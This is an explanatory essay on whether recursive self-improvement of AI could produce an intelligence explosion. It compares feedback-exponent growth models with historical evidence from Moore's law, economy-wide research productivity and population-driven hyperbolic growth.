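# Recursive self-improvement and ordinary technological progress: what extra feedback a singularity requires

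## Feedback, growth rates and singularities

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good had described the idea as early as 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) still treats the 1965 passage as the basic argument. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone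 would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

People have always used tools to make better tools, which is the same general kind of loop, but growth in modern times has stayed roughly exponential at most. Some further condition must hold for machines that improve machines to produce something different, and Good did not state it.

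Repeated improvement need not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose each machine designs a better successor every year, but each gain is half the size of the one before. A machine of ability 1 builds one of ability 1.5, followed by machines of 1.75 and 1.875. Ability rises every year but never reaches 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good: the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input holds back the feedback loop. Philosophers have since defended Good by adding the premise that more intelligent machines are proportionally better at designing machines.

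Real software can stop improving in this way. An optimising compiler turns source code into fast machine instructions, and programmers can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, puts the likely gain at perhaps 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second, with no further gain after a few more. The output does feed back into the process, but the new compiler uses the same optimisation methods as the old one and only runs them faster.

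### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Some of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from different uses of the term. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said the company had not reached that point. The two statements are compatible because they apply the term to different things.

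The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term most broadly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies it whether humans or machines do most of the work, and includes cases in which the gains only speed up progress by some multiple or die away. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, likewise find in *From AGI to ASI* that weak loops already exist, for instance in automated searches for better neural-network designs and in AI-assisted chip design. Cunningham and colleagues point out that under the loosest usage, which requires only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity qualifies.

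Yampolskiy, by contrast, defines recursive self-improvement strictly. The system must get "better at getting better", avoid diminishing returns, and make larger gains over time. A program that runs faster because its owner bought more memory does not count, but one that engineered a faster kind of memory would. The drawback of this definition is that it includes acceleration, so we can no longer ask whether recursive self-improvement accelerates.

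In a 2008 comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson distinguished two definitions of "recursive". If it means accelerating growth, then it is an open question whether any given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop of growth factors that each encourage the next, then it is an open question whether the loop accelerates, and Hanson knew of loops that did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a reason for caution when using the second definition. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show a loop, because the gains of one cycle have to add to the capacity for the next.

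In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found the label "self-improvement" applied to everything from a model that corrects its own draft to systems that carry out AI research. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the test or the mechanism by which it improves. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, so the number of papers on self-improving AI is poor evidence about intelligence explosions.

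Cunningham and colleagues get round the contested term by defining four others.

- A *feedback loop* exists when what a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow.
- *R&D automatability* arrives when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. It concerns ability only. Slow adoption or regulation might keep people in the job.
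- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI capabilities while every input from outside, such as human labour and computing power for training, stays fixed.
- An *intelligence explosion* is, for these authors, literal: capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most other writers use the phrase for any very rapid, self-driven rise.

None of these implies the others. A laboratory could automate all its research and still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than the machines improved. Progress can also accelerate before research is fully automated, because the definition holds human labour constant, not necessarily at zero. Identifying what makes a loop accelerate rather than fade requires some mathematics.

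### The growth equation

Let A measure how good a technology is, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises, in units of A per year. The usual way to let a technology affect its own progress is to write

dA/dt = k × A^p

where k sets the pace and p, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the present level of the technology bears on further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, A drops out and the growth rate never changes. If p is above 1, the growth rate climbs, and the technology's own progress is what makes it climb.

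Three technologies that start at A = 1 with k = 0.35 a year all initially grow at 35 per cent a year, so they are indistinguishable at first. With t in years, the solutions are (1 + 0.175t)² for p = 0.5, the ordinary exponential e^(0.35t) for p = 1, and 1 / (1 − 0.35t) for p = 2.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for A to go from 1 to 2 | 2.37 years | 1.98 years | 1.43 years |
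| Time from 2 to 4 | 3.35 years | 1.98 years | 0.71 years |
| Time from 4 to 8 | 4.73 years | 1.98 years | 0.36 years |
| Growth rate at A = 8 | 12% a year | 35% a year | 280% a year |
| Level after 2.8 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 50 |

With p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth rate declines. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", which can mislead because the technology keeps improving forever and eventually passes any given level.

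With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of 1.43 years, 0.71 years, 0.36 years and so on add up to about 2.86 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. At that date the denominator in the solution reaches zero and the solution has no finite value, which is called a finite-time singularity. Every exponent above 1 produces one in this equation, although Ord shows that growth under other equations can outpace every exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

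Economists would call p the elasticity of the speed of progress, dA/dt, with respect to the level of the technology, A. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held still. If A rises by one per cent, dA/dt rises by about half a per cent when p = 0.5, by one per cent when p = 1, and by about two per cent when p = 2. On a graph of dA/dt against A with logarithmic axes, p is the slope.

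The dividing line is p = 1 because going from 2 to 4 takes twice as large a gain as going from 1 to 2. If a technology twice as good also progresses twice as fast, both doublings take the same time. If it progresses four times as fast, the doubling time halves. If it progresses only 1.4 times as fast, as with p = 0.5, its absolute gains still increase every year, but it grows more slowly than exponentially.

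This assumes that k is constant, which it seldom is over long stretches of history. If k itself rises by 17.5 per cent a year, perhaps because more and more people do research, then the technology with p = 0.5 grows at a steady 35 per cent for ever, and its chart of A shows the same exponential as the one with p = 1. A smooth exponential record could therefore come either from feedback strong enough to sustain the growth or from a growing number of researchers. This is why the definition of self-sustaining acceleration has to hold the outside inputs fixed.

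Without outside help, growth is exactly exponential only if p is exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) reaches a similar but broader conclusion. According to its summary, a process that can make significant progress in developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off explosively) once it is turned on itself, and progress on a human scale is unbelievably unlikely. The equation supports this only partly. An exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, and growth eventually flatlines or takes off on either side of it, but this can take a long time. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 1.91 years, against 1.98 for the exponential, and each later doubling is about 7 per cent shorter than the last, so the doubling time has halved only when the technology is 1,024 times better than at the start. The singularity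 comes at about 28.6 years, but for the first few years noisy measurements would look like ordinary exponential growth.

Whether growth is linear or exponential also depends partly on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same record becomes exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent instead. The equation is best justified when A counts something with a natural zero, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, and less justified when A stands for intelligence.

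### Speed and shape

A technology can advance very fast even with an exponent well below 1. Suppose a large new budget or one excellent tool multiplies k by ten and leaves p unchanged. The technology with p = 0.5 now doubles in 0.24 years, then in 0.33, then in 0.47. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time it used to, but still takes longer than the one before.

After two years, that sped-up technology stands at about 20, while the one with p = 2 and the original k stands at 3.3. The p = 2 technology is still behind after two years and nine months, and takes the lead about a month before its singularity. For nearly the whole period, anyone judging by speed of progress would have picked the wrong technology as the explosive one.

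Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a model specific to AI research. In the model, a small gain in AI's research ability has two effects. It raises the productivity of later research, after losses such as good ideas that nobody tests or builds into the next system, and it makes further progress harder. Burtsev divides the first effect by the second and calls the result a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. If the number is above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, this test is equivalent to asking whether p exceeds 1.

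The overall pace of research does not affect that ratio, because in Burtsev's equation it multiplies both the amplifying and the damping terms. More computing power, money or staff can therefore make capabilities rise faster without changing the reproduction number. This means that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop just above the threshold may at first amplify too slowly to notice, while a well-funded field below it may advance quickly. This result holds for the simplest version of the model. Burtsev allows that bottlenecks such as human review may tighten as the volume of work grows, in which case a larger effort could lower the reproduction number.

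Yudkowsky's essay gives an everyday example. A man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it hears about compound interest and buys a $10,000 bond, which pays him $500 a year. He spends the $500 too, so his cumulative earnings still rise in a straight line, only half a per cent more steeply. If he had put $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, the holding would have grown exponentially, by about 4 per cent a year. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky suggests giving the man a windfall and seeing whether his earning power rises as a result, which it does not for the man with one bond.

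The essay then applies the idea to Moore's law, the trend by which computer chips double in power about every year and a half. While human engineers design the chips, the speed of computers, s, grows exponentially, which in suitable units is ds/dt = s. Yudkowsky then imagines that the engineers, and the whole economy around them, are themselves software running on the chips they make. Doubling s would let them do twice as much thinking in a calendar year. If chip progress depends on how much thinking they have done, rather than on how much calendar time has passed, the equation becomes ds/dt = s × s. Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produces a singularity.

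No one could have predicted this from the historical record alone. Human brains run at a constant speed, so "exponential in years" and "exponential in years of thinking" fit the past equally well. Choosing between them requires a view about what causes the progress. Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic and offers it only as an illustration, and he concedes in the comments that adding this kind of feedback to a process need not produce a take-off. If the returns are weak enough, the process with feedback is slower than the original.

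### What a singularity in a model means

No computer will perform infinitely many calculations in a finite time. Yudkowsky notes, right after deriving his singularity, that this would require physical laws of a different character from any now known. Ord, who has worked through the mathematics of the most explosive cases, is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Those who use the models expect them to stop matching reality before the predicted date. Physicists often interpret singularities in their own models the same way, as a sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over first.

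A model with a singularity can still be useful for a technology that has a ceiling, provided the ceiling is far above the starting level. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − A/1000) gives the technology with p = 2 a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level and removes the singularity. The limited technology still reaches A = 8 after 2.51 years, compared with 2.50 for the unlimited version. At 2.86 years, when the unlimited version goes to infinity, the limited one is at about 185, and eleven days later it is within one per cent of its ceiling. To somebody living through this growth, the ceiling would make no difference until the end. If the ceiling were at 3 instead of 1,000, the technology would run out of room before it had doubled twice, and the exponent would hardly matter.

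According to Ord, proponents of such models therefore claim only that hyperbolic growth (which the equation gives when p is above 1) fits some substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential. Genewein and colleagues accept that this could happen with AI, but add that friction in finite natural systems usually lowers growth rates far short of the singularity, bending the curve into an S. Nobody knows where friction would set in for automated AI research.

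Popular usage has blurred the meaning of "singularity". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) repeats an account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, but Vinge himself ties the word to the creation of superhuman intellect. Neither meaning involves an equation. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, including exponential ones, which have no mathematical singularity.

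The exponent may also change as AI improves. Burtsev works out a case in which the research opportunities within one approach to AI are finite. As capability nears their limit, each further step becomes harder without bound and the reproduction number falls towards zero. A loop that had been amplifying itself therefore falls back below the threshold, at least until a new idea creates more opportunities. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect the elasticities to change as AI improves, so growth could accelerate by itself for a time and then stop doing so. They would consider even a temporary acceleration of this kind notable.

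## How tools improve tools in human-driven progress

A machinist can use a lathe to cut the screws and shafts of a more accurate lathe. Engineers design computer chips with demanding software, which runs better on their previous chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several such loops that never led to runaway growth, among them chip design and teaching, since teachers learn from other teachers. Its example of a single firm suggests that the feedback from production to research is too weak to sustain itself. The firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than sixteen years to recover what it spent on research and cannot fund a growing research programme from the savings.

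The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to strengthen the loop on purpose. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) was his plan for raising people's ability to cope with complex problems, which the published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), explained as understanding them faster and better and finding solutions. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, one of the research questions behind the plan was how to improve a capability much faster than before, so as to drive the change "up an exponential curve". Part of the answer was bootstrapping, the strategy that people who build better tools for thinking should use them to build the next ones. In a later account, Engelbart described bootstrapping as a strategy for networks of organisations, which would work together on their means of improvement and develop tools alongside people's skills and procedures.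 The same account treated the computer mouse, which came out of his laboratory, as a secondary product of the larger plan.

### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that what Engelbart proposed was already happening. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of technology supplies better methods for creating the next, so technology grows exponentially and the rate of exponential growth also rises. His best evidence came from computing, where the calculations per second that a given sum could buy doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century and about every year by the century's end.

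A short mathematical model in the same essay assumes that computing power rises in proportion to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. This is the growth equation with p equal to 1, which gives an ordinary exponential. Even with this generous assumption about feedback from tools, Kurzweil obtained a rising growth rate only by adding that spending on computation also grows exponentially.

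If they did, growth rates should have climbed as technology improved. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) points out that income per person in the United States has instead grown at a fairly stable 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even though researchers moved from pen and paper to supercomputers over that period. Growth did speed up over the much longer run of history, in an era when better technology increased the population. Income is also a blunt measure of technology, and Kurzweil could fairly object that it misses much of what computers have done. A better test needs an equation that separates the effect of better tools from that of more researchers.

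### Jones's equation

Economists had run into the same difficulty in their own theory. Around 1990 Paul Romer and others built models in which the growth rate is proportional to the total amount of research. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows what follows when the population grows exponentially in such a model: the growth rate of income per person grows exponentially too. That is close to Kurzweil's conclusion, and it rests on the same assumption about feedback. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts the prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits. Its central equation is

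dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- *A* is the stock of ideas. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so in practice A is a measure of productivity, or of one technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda), the parallel-work exponent, describes what happens when more of them work at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
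- *β* (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, that is, how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for everything else that affects the pace.

The exponent 1 − β measures the net effect of past discoveries on research. They give researchers better instruments and methods, but people also tend to make the easy discoveries first. With β at zero, a given team achieves the same percentage improvement each year, as Romer assumes. With β between 0 and 1, the team makes larger absolute gains as A rises, but smaller percentage gains. With β above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

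If the number of researchers stays constant, so does δ × L^λ, and Jones's equation becomes the growth equation with p = 1 − β. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. When β is positive, p is below 1, so the growth rate falls as A grows, and each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

For growth to hold steady, the top of that fraction has to rise as fast as the bottom. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. If the technology grows at rate g, then A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

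g = λn / β

This exponential growth doesn't require any parameter to have an exact value, whereas the earlier kind requires p to be exactly 1. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the difficulty of further progress rises faster than research effort, and the growth rate falls. If it grows more slowly, effort rises faster than difficulty, and the rate recovers.

The return to the steady rate can take a long time. Jones considers an economy that is growing at 2 per cent a year but can sustain only 1 per cent, for instance because it has just moved more people into research. Half of the excess growth disappears within 14 years if β is 3, but this takes 203 years if β is 0.2. In a field with a low β, people could easily mistake the effects of a one-time boost for a permanent feature of the technology.

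### The researchers behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated β from research productivity, which it defined as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired. If β were zero, research productivity would stay level, and a tenfold increase in the effective number of researchers would bring a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

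*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that research productivity fell in almost every case it examined. In the United States, productivity growth was flat or declining from the 1930s to the 2000s while research effort rose many times over. The other cases included yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the paper's fame more to this pattern across varied fields than to the growth theory it set out to test.

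The best-known case is Moore's law, measured here by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for four decades, or grew by about 35 per cent a year. By the end, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a rise of about 7 per cent a year. With λ set to 1, the steady-growth formula gives 35 = 7/β, so β is 0.2.

On those numbers, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, annual growth in transistor counts would have slowed from 35 per cent to about 9 per cent after forty years. Counts would have risen about 800-fold over that period, compared with 1.2-million-fold at a steady 35 per cent. If β had been zero and hiring had gone ahead as it did, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold, to 630 per cent a year, and transistor counts would now double about every forty days.

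Chips are a harder test for Kurzweil than income per person, because they are the technology in which tools most plainly help make their successors. Their growth rate did not rise even with 18 times as many researchers. Kurzweil's record of computing over the whole twentieth century does show doubling times getting shorter, but Jones's equation can also produce that pattern if research effort grew faster in the later decades.

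For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1.

| | Chips | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to ideas (β) | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Feedback exponent (p = 1 − β) | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Growth that 7% a year more research effort can sustain | 35% a year | 2.3% a year |
| Research effort needed to keep the same growth rate after the technology doubles | 1.15 times as much | 8.6 times as much |

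Cunningham and colleagues describe p as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That description fits agriculture, where β is around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. For chips, p is 0.8, which is not so far from 1, and a fixed group of chip researchers would slow down only gradually, with each doubling taking about 15 per cent longer than the last. The figures for agriculture and chips may not apply to AI software, which has to be estimated separately.

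Technologies also improve one another across industries. Chips help to design drugs and aircraft, and better machine tools help to build chip factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. A study of a single technology may miss these effects, but the economy-wide figure includes whatever American industries have gained from one another's tools, and it shows much steeper diminishing returns than the figure for chips.

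### Objections to the measurements

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the work of Bloom and colleagues, who infer ideas from growth in output instead of observing them. That inference assumes that ideas and growth move one for one. Fort and colleagues count patents instead, using census records on all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period, and so did measures that give more weight to influential patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s it could expect 4.8 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents do not account for declined.

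These results seriously weaken the claim that ideas as such are harder to find, although patents cover only some ideas and Fort and colleagues do not present their estimates as causal. They do less to weaken the claim that matters to feedback, which concerns how fast technology improves for a given effort. In Fort and colleagues' own data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Regulation or changing market structure may have held growth back, in which case 3.1 overstates the true β. But with λ at 1, β would be zero only if these forces had held growth to a third of what it would otherwise have been. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now gain less from other firms' ideas, which would itself mean weaker feedback. The chip estimate avoids most of the dispute because it uses transistor counts, not sales.

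One weakness of the estimate is that it depends on which companies are included. The blog Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues tried several selections, and that including Intel has the largest effect, sharply lowering measured productivity. Perhaps one very large company got worse at finding chip ideas, while the ideas themselves did not get much harder to find. The published estimate is near the middle of the alternatives, so it does not depend on the most pessimistic selection, but a β of 0.2 is less precise than it looks.

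Counting researchers can also mislead. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which research productivity falls because people with less aptitude for research join the profession as it expands. Such a decline would be temporary. The estimates also depend on the assumption that λ equals 1, since we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from a record of steady growth. If λ is 0.5 instead, the estimate for chips drops to 0.1 and the estimate for the economy drops to about 1.6.

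The contrast between 0.2 and 3.1 also partly reflects how progress is measured. Doubling the number of transistors does not make a computer twice as useful. If it raised usefulness by only about 7 per cent, usefulness would grow a tenth as fast as the transistor count, and β for chips measured by usefulness would be 2, so the gap is easy to overinterpret. But neither this change of units nor a different λ can make a positive β negative, and the sign of β determines whether a fixed group of researchers speeds up or slows down.

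Some economists accept that total research effort has soared without speeding up growth, but reject Jones's explanation. In their models, a larger population creates more kinds of product, and the extra researchers spread out over them. Each product line keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate, so exponential growth could continue without any population growth. Jones replies that this requires two coincidences: β must be exactly zero within each line, and the number of lines must rise exactly in proportion to the population. Bloom and colleagues found diminishing returns within individual products and firms, which is evidence against the first.

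### Where the extra effort came from

If β is positive, something other than the technology's own feedback must have kept growth going. Jones gives a rough breakdown of the 2 per cent annual growth in American income per person since 1950. More schooling contributed about 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of people in work contributed 0.2. Declining discrimination against women and Black Americans allowed better use of talent, which contributed perhaps 0.3. The number of researchers also grew, adding 0.7 points through a rising share of people doing research and 0.3 through population growth.

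Most of these sources will run out. Average schooling rose from 4 years to 13 over the twentieth century and has since levelled off among new cohorts. The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. Only population growth can continue indefinitely, which is why it is the only one of these sources that appears in the long-run formula, as n.

Jones thinks it unlikely that better researchers could take the place of more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years makes every researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but society gets that gain only once. For the quality of researchers to keep growing exponentially, each generation would have to learn more per hour of study in proportion to how much its parents knew, and there is essentially no evidence that people do.

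Tools, unlike schooling, can keep improving. A chip designer today works with computers vastly faster than those of 1971. But Bloom and colleagues measured β over the decades when designers were getting those faster computers, so their figure of 0.2 already includes the benefit. Faster computers slowed the decline in research productivity but did not reverse it.

In Jones's equation, a rise in A does not increase the number of researchers, L. The population can grow exponentially even without a rise in A, because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. A faster workstation lets an engineer test more designs in a day, but the company still has to hire someone if it wants a second engineer.

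## Population growth as an earlier feedback on invention

For most of history, better technology increased the number of people who could invent things. Farmers who learned to get more food from the same land could feed more children, and some of those children grew up to have ideas of their own. Kremer (1993) argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that this loop made the human population grow super-exponentially for most of the past million years. If Kremer is right, human-driven progress accelerated through its own feedback during that time.

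The loop depends on people being able to share ideas without using them up. A plough works one field at a time, but any number of farmers can copy its design, so inventing something takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

### Kremer's two steps

Kremer starts with the effect of technology on population. Let A be the level of technology, as before, and N the number of people. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. If land accounts for a third of output, total output is A × N^(2/3), and income per person is A / N^(1/3). Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises when income per person is above some subsistence level and falls when it is below. Income per person therefore keeps returning to that level, which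 requires N to rise in proportion to A³. If A doubles, the population eventually becomes eight times as large, with no change in income per person. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology.

The other step is the effect of population on technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then g × N, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives

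dN/dt = 3g × N²

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2, so it leads to a finite-time singularity. The singularity requires both steps. With a fixed population, technology would grow at a constant rate, and if technology grew at a constant rate regardless of population, the population would grow only exponentially.

The loop can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, although the second step assumes that they do not. In Jones's equation, a one per cent improvement in technology makes the next proportional improvement about β per cent harder. In Kremer's model, the same improvement also brings 3 per cent more people, who do about 3λ per cent more research. Growth speeds up as long as 3λ is greater than β, so if λ is 1, β can be anything below 3. Kremer's calibration, which combines the ancient record with modern growth rates, puts λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, which satisfies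 this condition.

### The population record

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC, when perhaps 125,000 early humans were alive, to 1990. His figures imply the following doublings since the year 1.

| World population | Reached in about | Time taken to double |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1 | |
| 340 million | 1150 | 1,150 years |
| 680 million | 1733 | 580 years |
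| 1.36 billion | 1878 | 145 years |
| 2.72 billion | 1954 | 75 years |
| 5.44 billion | 1991 | 37 years |

The model makes the population growth rate proportional to population. Across the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passes close to the origin, as the model requires. Kremer found a similar relationship in the data after 200 BC and in three other scholars' population estimates. When he estimated the power of population instead of fixing it at one, the results ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

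If growth did accelerate over the long run, a growing number of inventors explains it much better than improving tools do. Kremer calculates that technology would have needed a feedback exponent of about 4 to accelerate through its own feedback, with population merely following. Productivity roughly doubled after the Second World War, which with that exponent would have made the growth rate of technology eight times as high, but nothing like this happened.

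Kremer's other test uses a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The model predicts that the larger regions, which started with more people, advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs and bone tools of mainland Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

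The chance of five regions falling into this order at random is only 1 in 120. This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The model predicts exact numbers less well. When Kremer set it to match the population density of the Old World in 1500, it predicted about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

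Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, researchers in electrical engineering, had already fitted this kind of curve in 1960. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. They had no economic model. They reasoned that animals in a limited space mostly compete with one another, while people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster.

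In their formula, world population is approximately 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The population doubles each time the remaining period halves, and it becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they meant the date as a joke.

The curve stayed close to the actual population for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms finds the population still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. The population then fell behind the curve, which gives 6.7 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 18 billion for late 2016, when there were about 7.5 billion. When the day came, world population was about 8.3 billion. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen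 by half. If Kremer's relationship between population and growth still held, today's population would be growing by more than 4 per cent a year.

### How the loop broke

Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, not while they were running out of food. This is evidence against finite resources as the cause, although *End of the world in 2026?* says the model's main weakness is that it ignores them.

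Kremer's fuller model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly, since families can grow only so fast. While technology improved slowly, extra births absorbed the gains, and income per person stayed the same. As technology sped up, output began to grow faster than population, and incomes rose. Above a certain income, people started having fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons, including that time spent raising children costs more when wages are high and that parents invest more in each child's education. After this change, called the demographic transition, higher output no longer led to more births.

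Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes labour over the last 10,000 years as accumulable, meaning that the economy could use its output to produce more labour. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer produced extra people.

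The same theory can therefore explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth that followed. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that models with diminishing returns to ideas allow super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people, and that without that link, the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising.

Roodman raises a difficulty for this account. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate. If steady income growth depends on population growth, it should have slowed. Jones's breakdown of American growth partly resolves this, because it includes temporary gains that made up for slower population growth. The full effect of the broken feedback loop may therefore still be to come.

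### Roodman's fit to world output

World output kept growing after birth rates fell, and Roodman examined whether its history still points towards a singularity. The data run from 10,000 BC, when four million people living on $400 a year each produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. In Roodman's equation, the growth rate depends on the level of output raised to some power. Random shocks, such as plagues and wars, also continually raise or lower output, which affects all later growth.

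The best estimate of that power is 0.55, which means a feedback exponent of 1.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Roodman used the fitted equation to simulate thousands of histories, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Fitting the equation to other selections of the data gives median years between 2041 and 2060.

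That near-certainty holds only if the equation is correct. Because the equation has a single variable, it cannot represent a world in which output keeps rising but population stops responding to it. Roodman also found direct evidence that the equation is missing something. For a series of dates, he fitted it to the earlier data and used it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four figures since 1990 were low. The errors of a correct model would have been scattered more evenly.

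The recent slowdown is also visible without statistical analysis. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, beginning in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still. Output therefore stopped accelerating within a few years of the peak in population growth. We would expect this if population had been driving the acceleration, but a single coincidence in timing is weak evidence.

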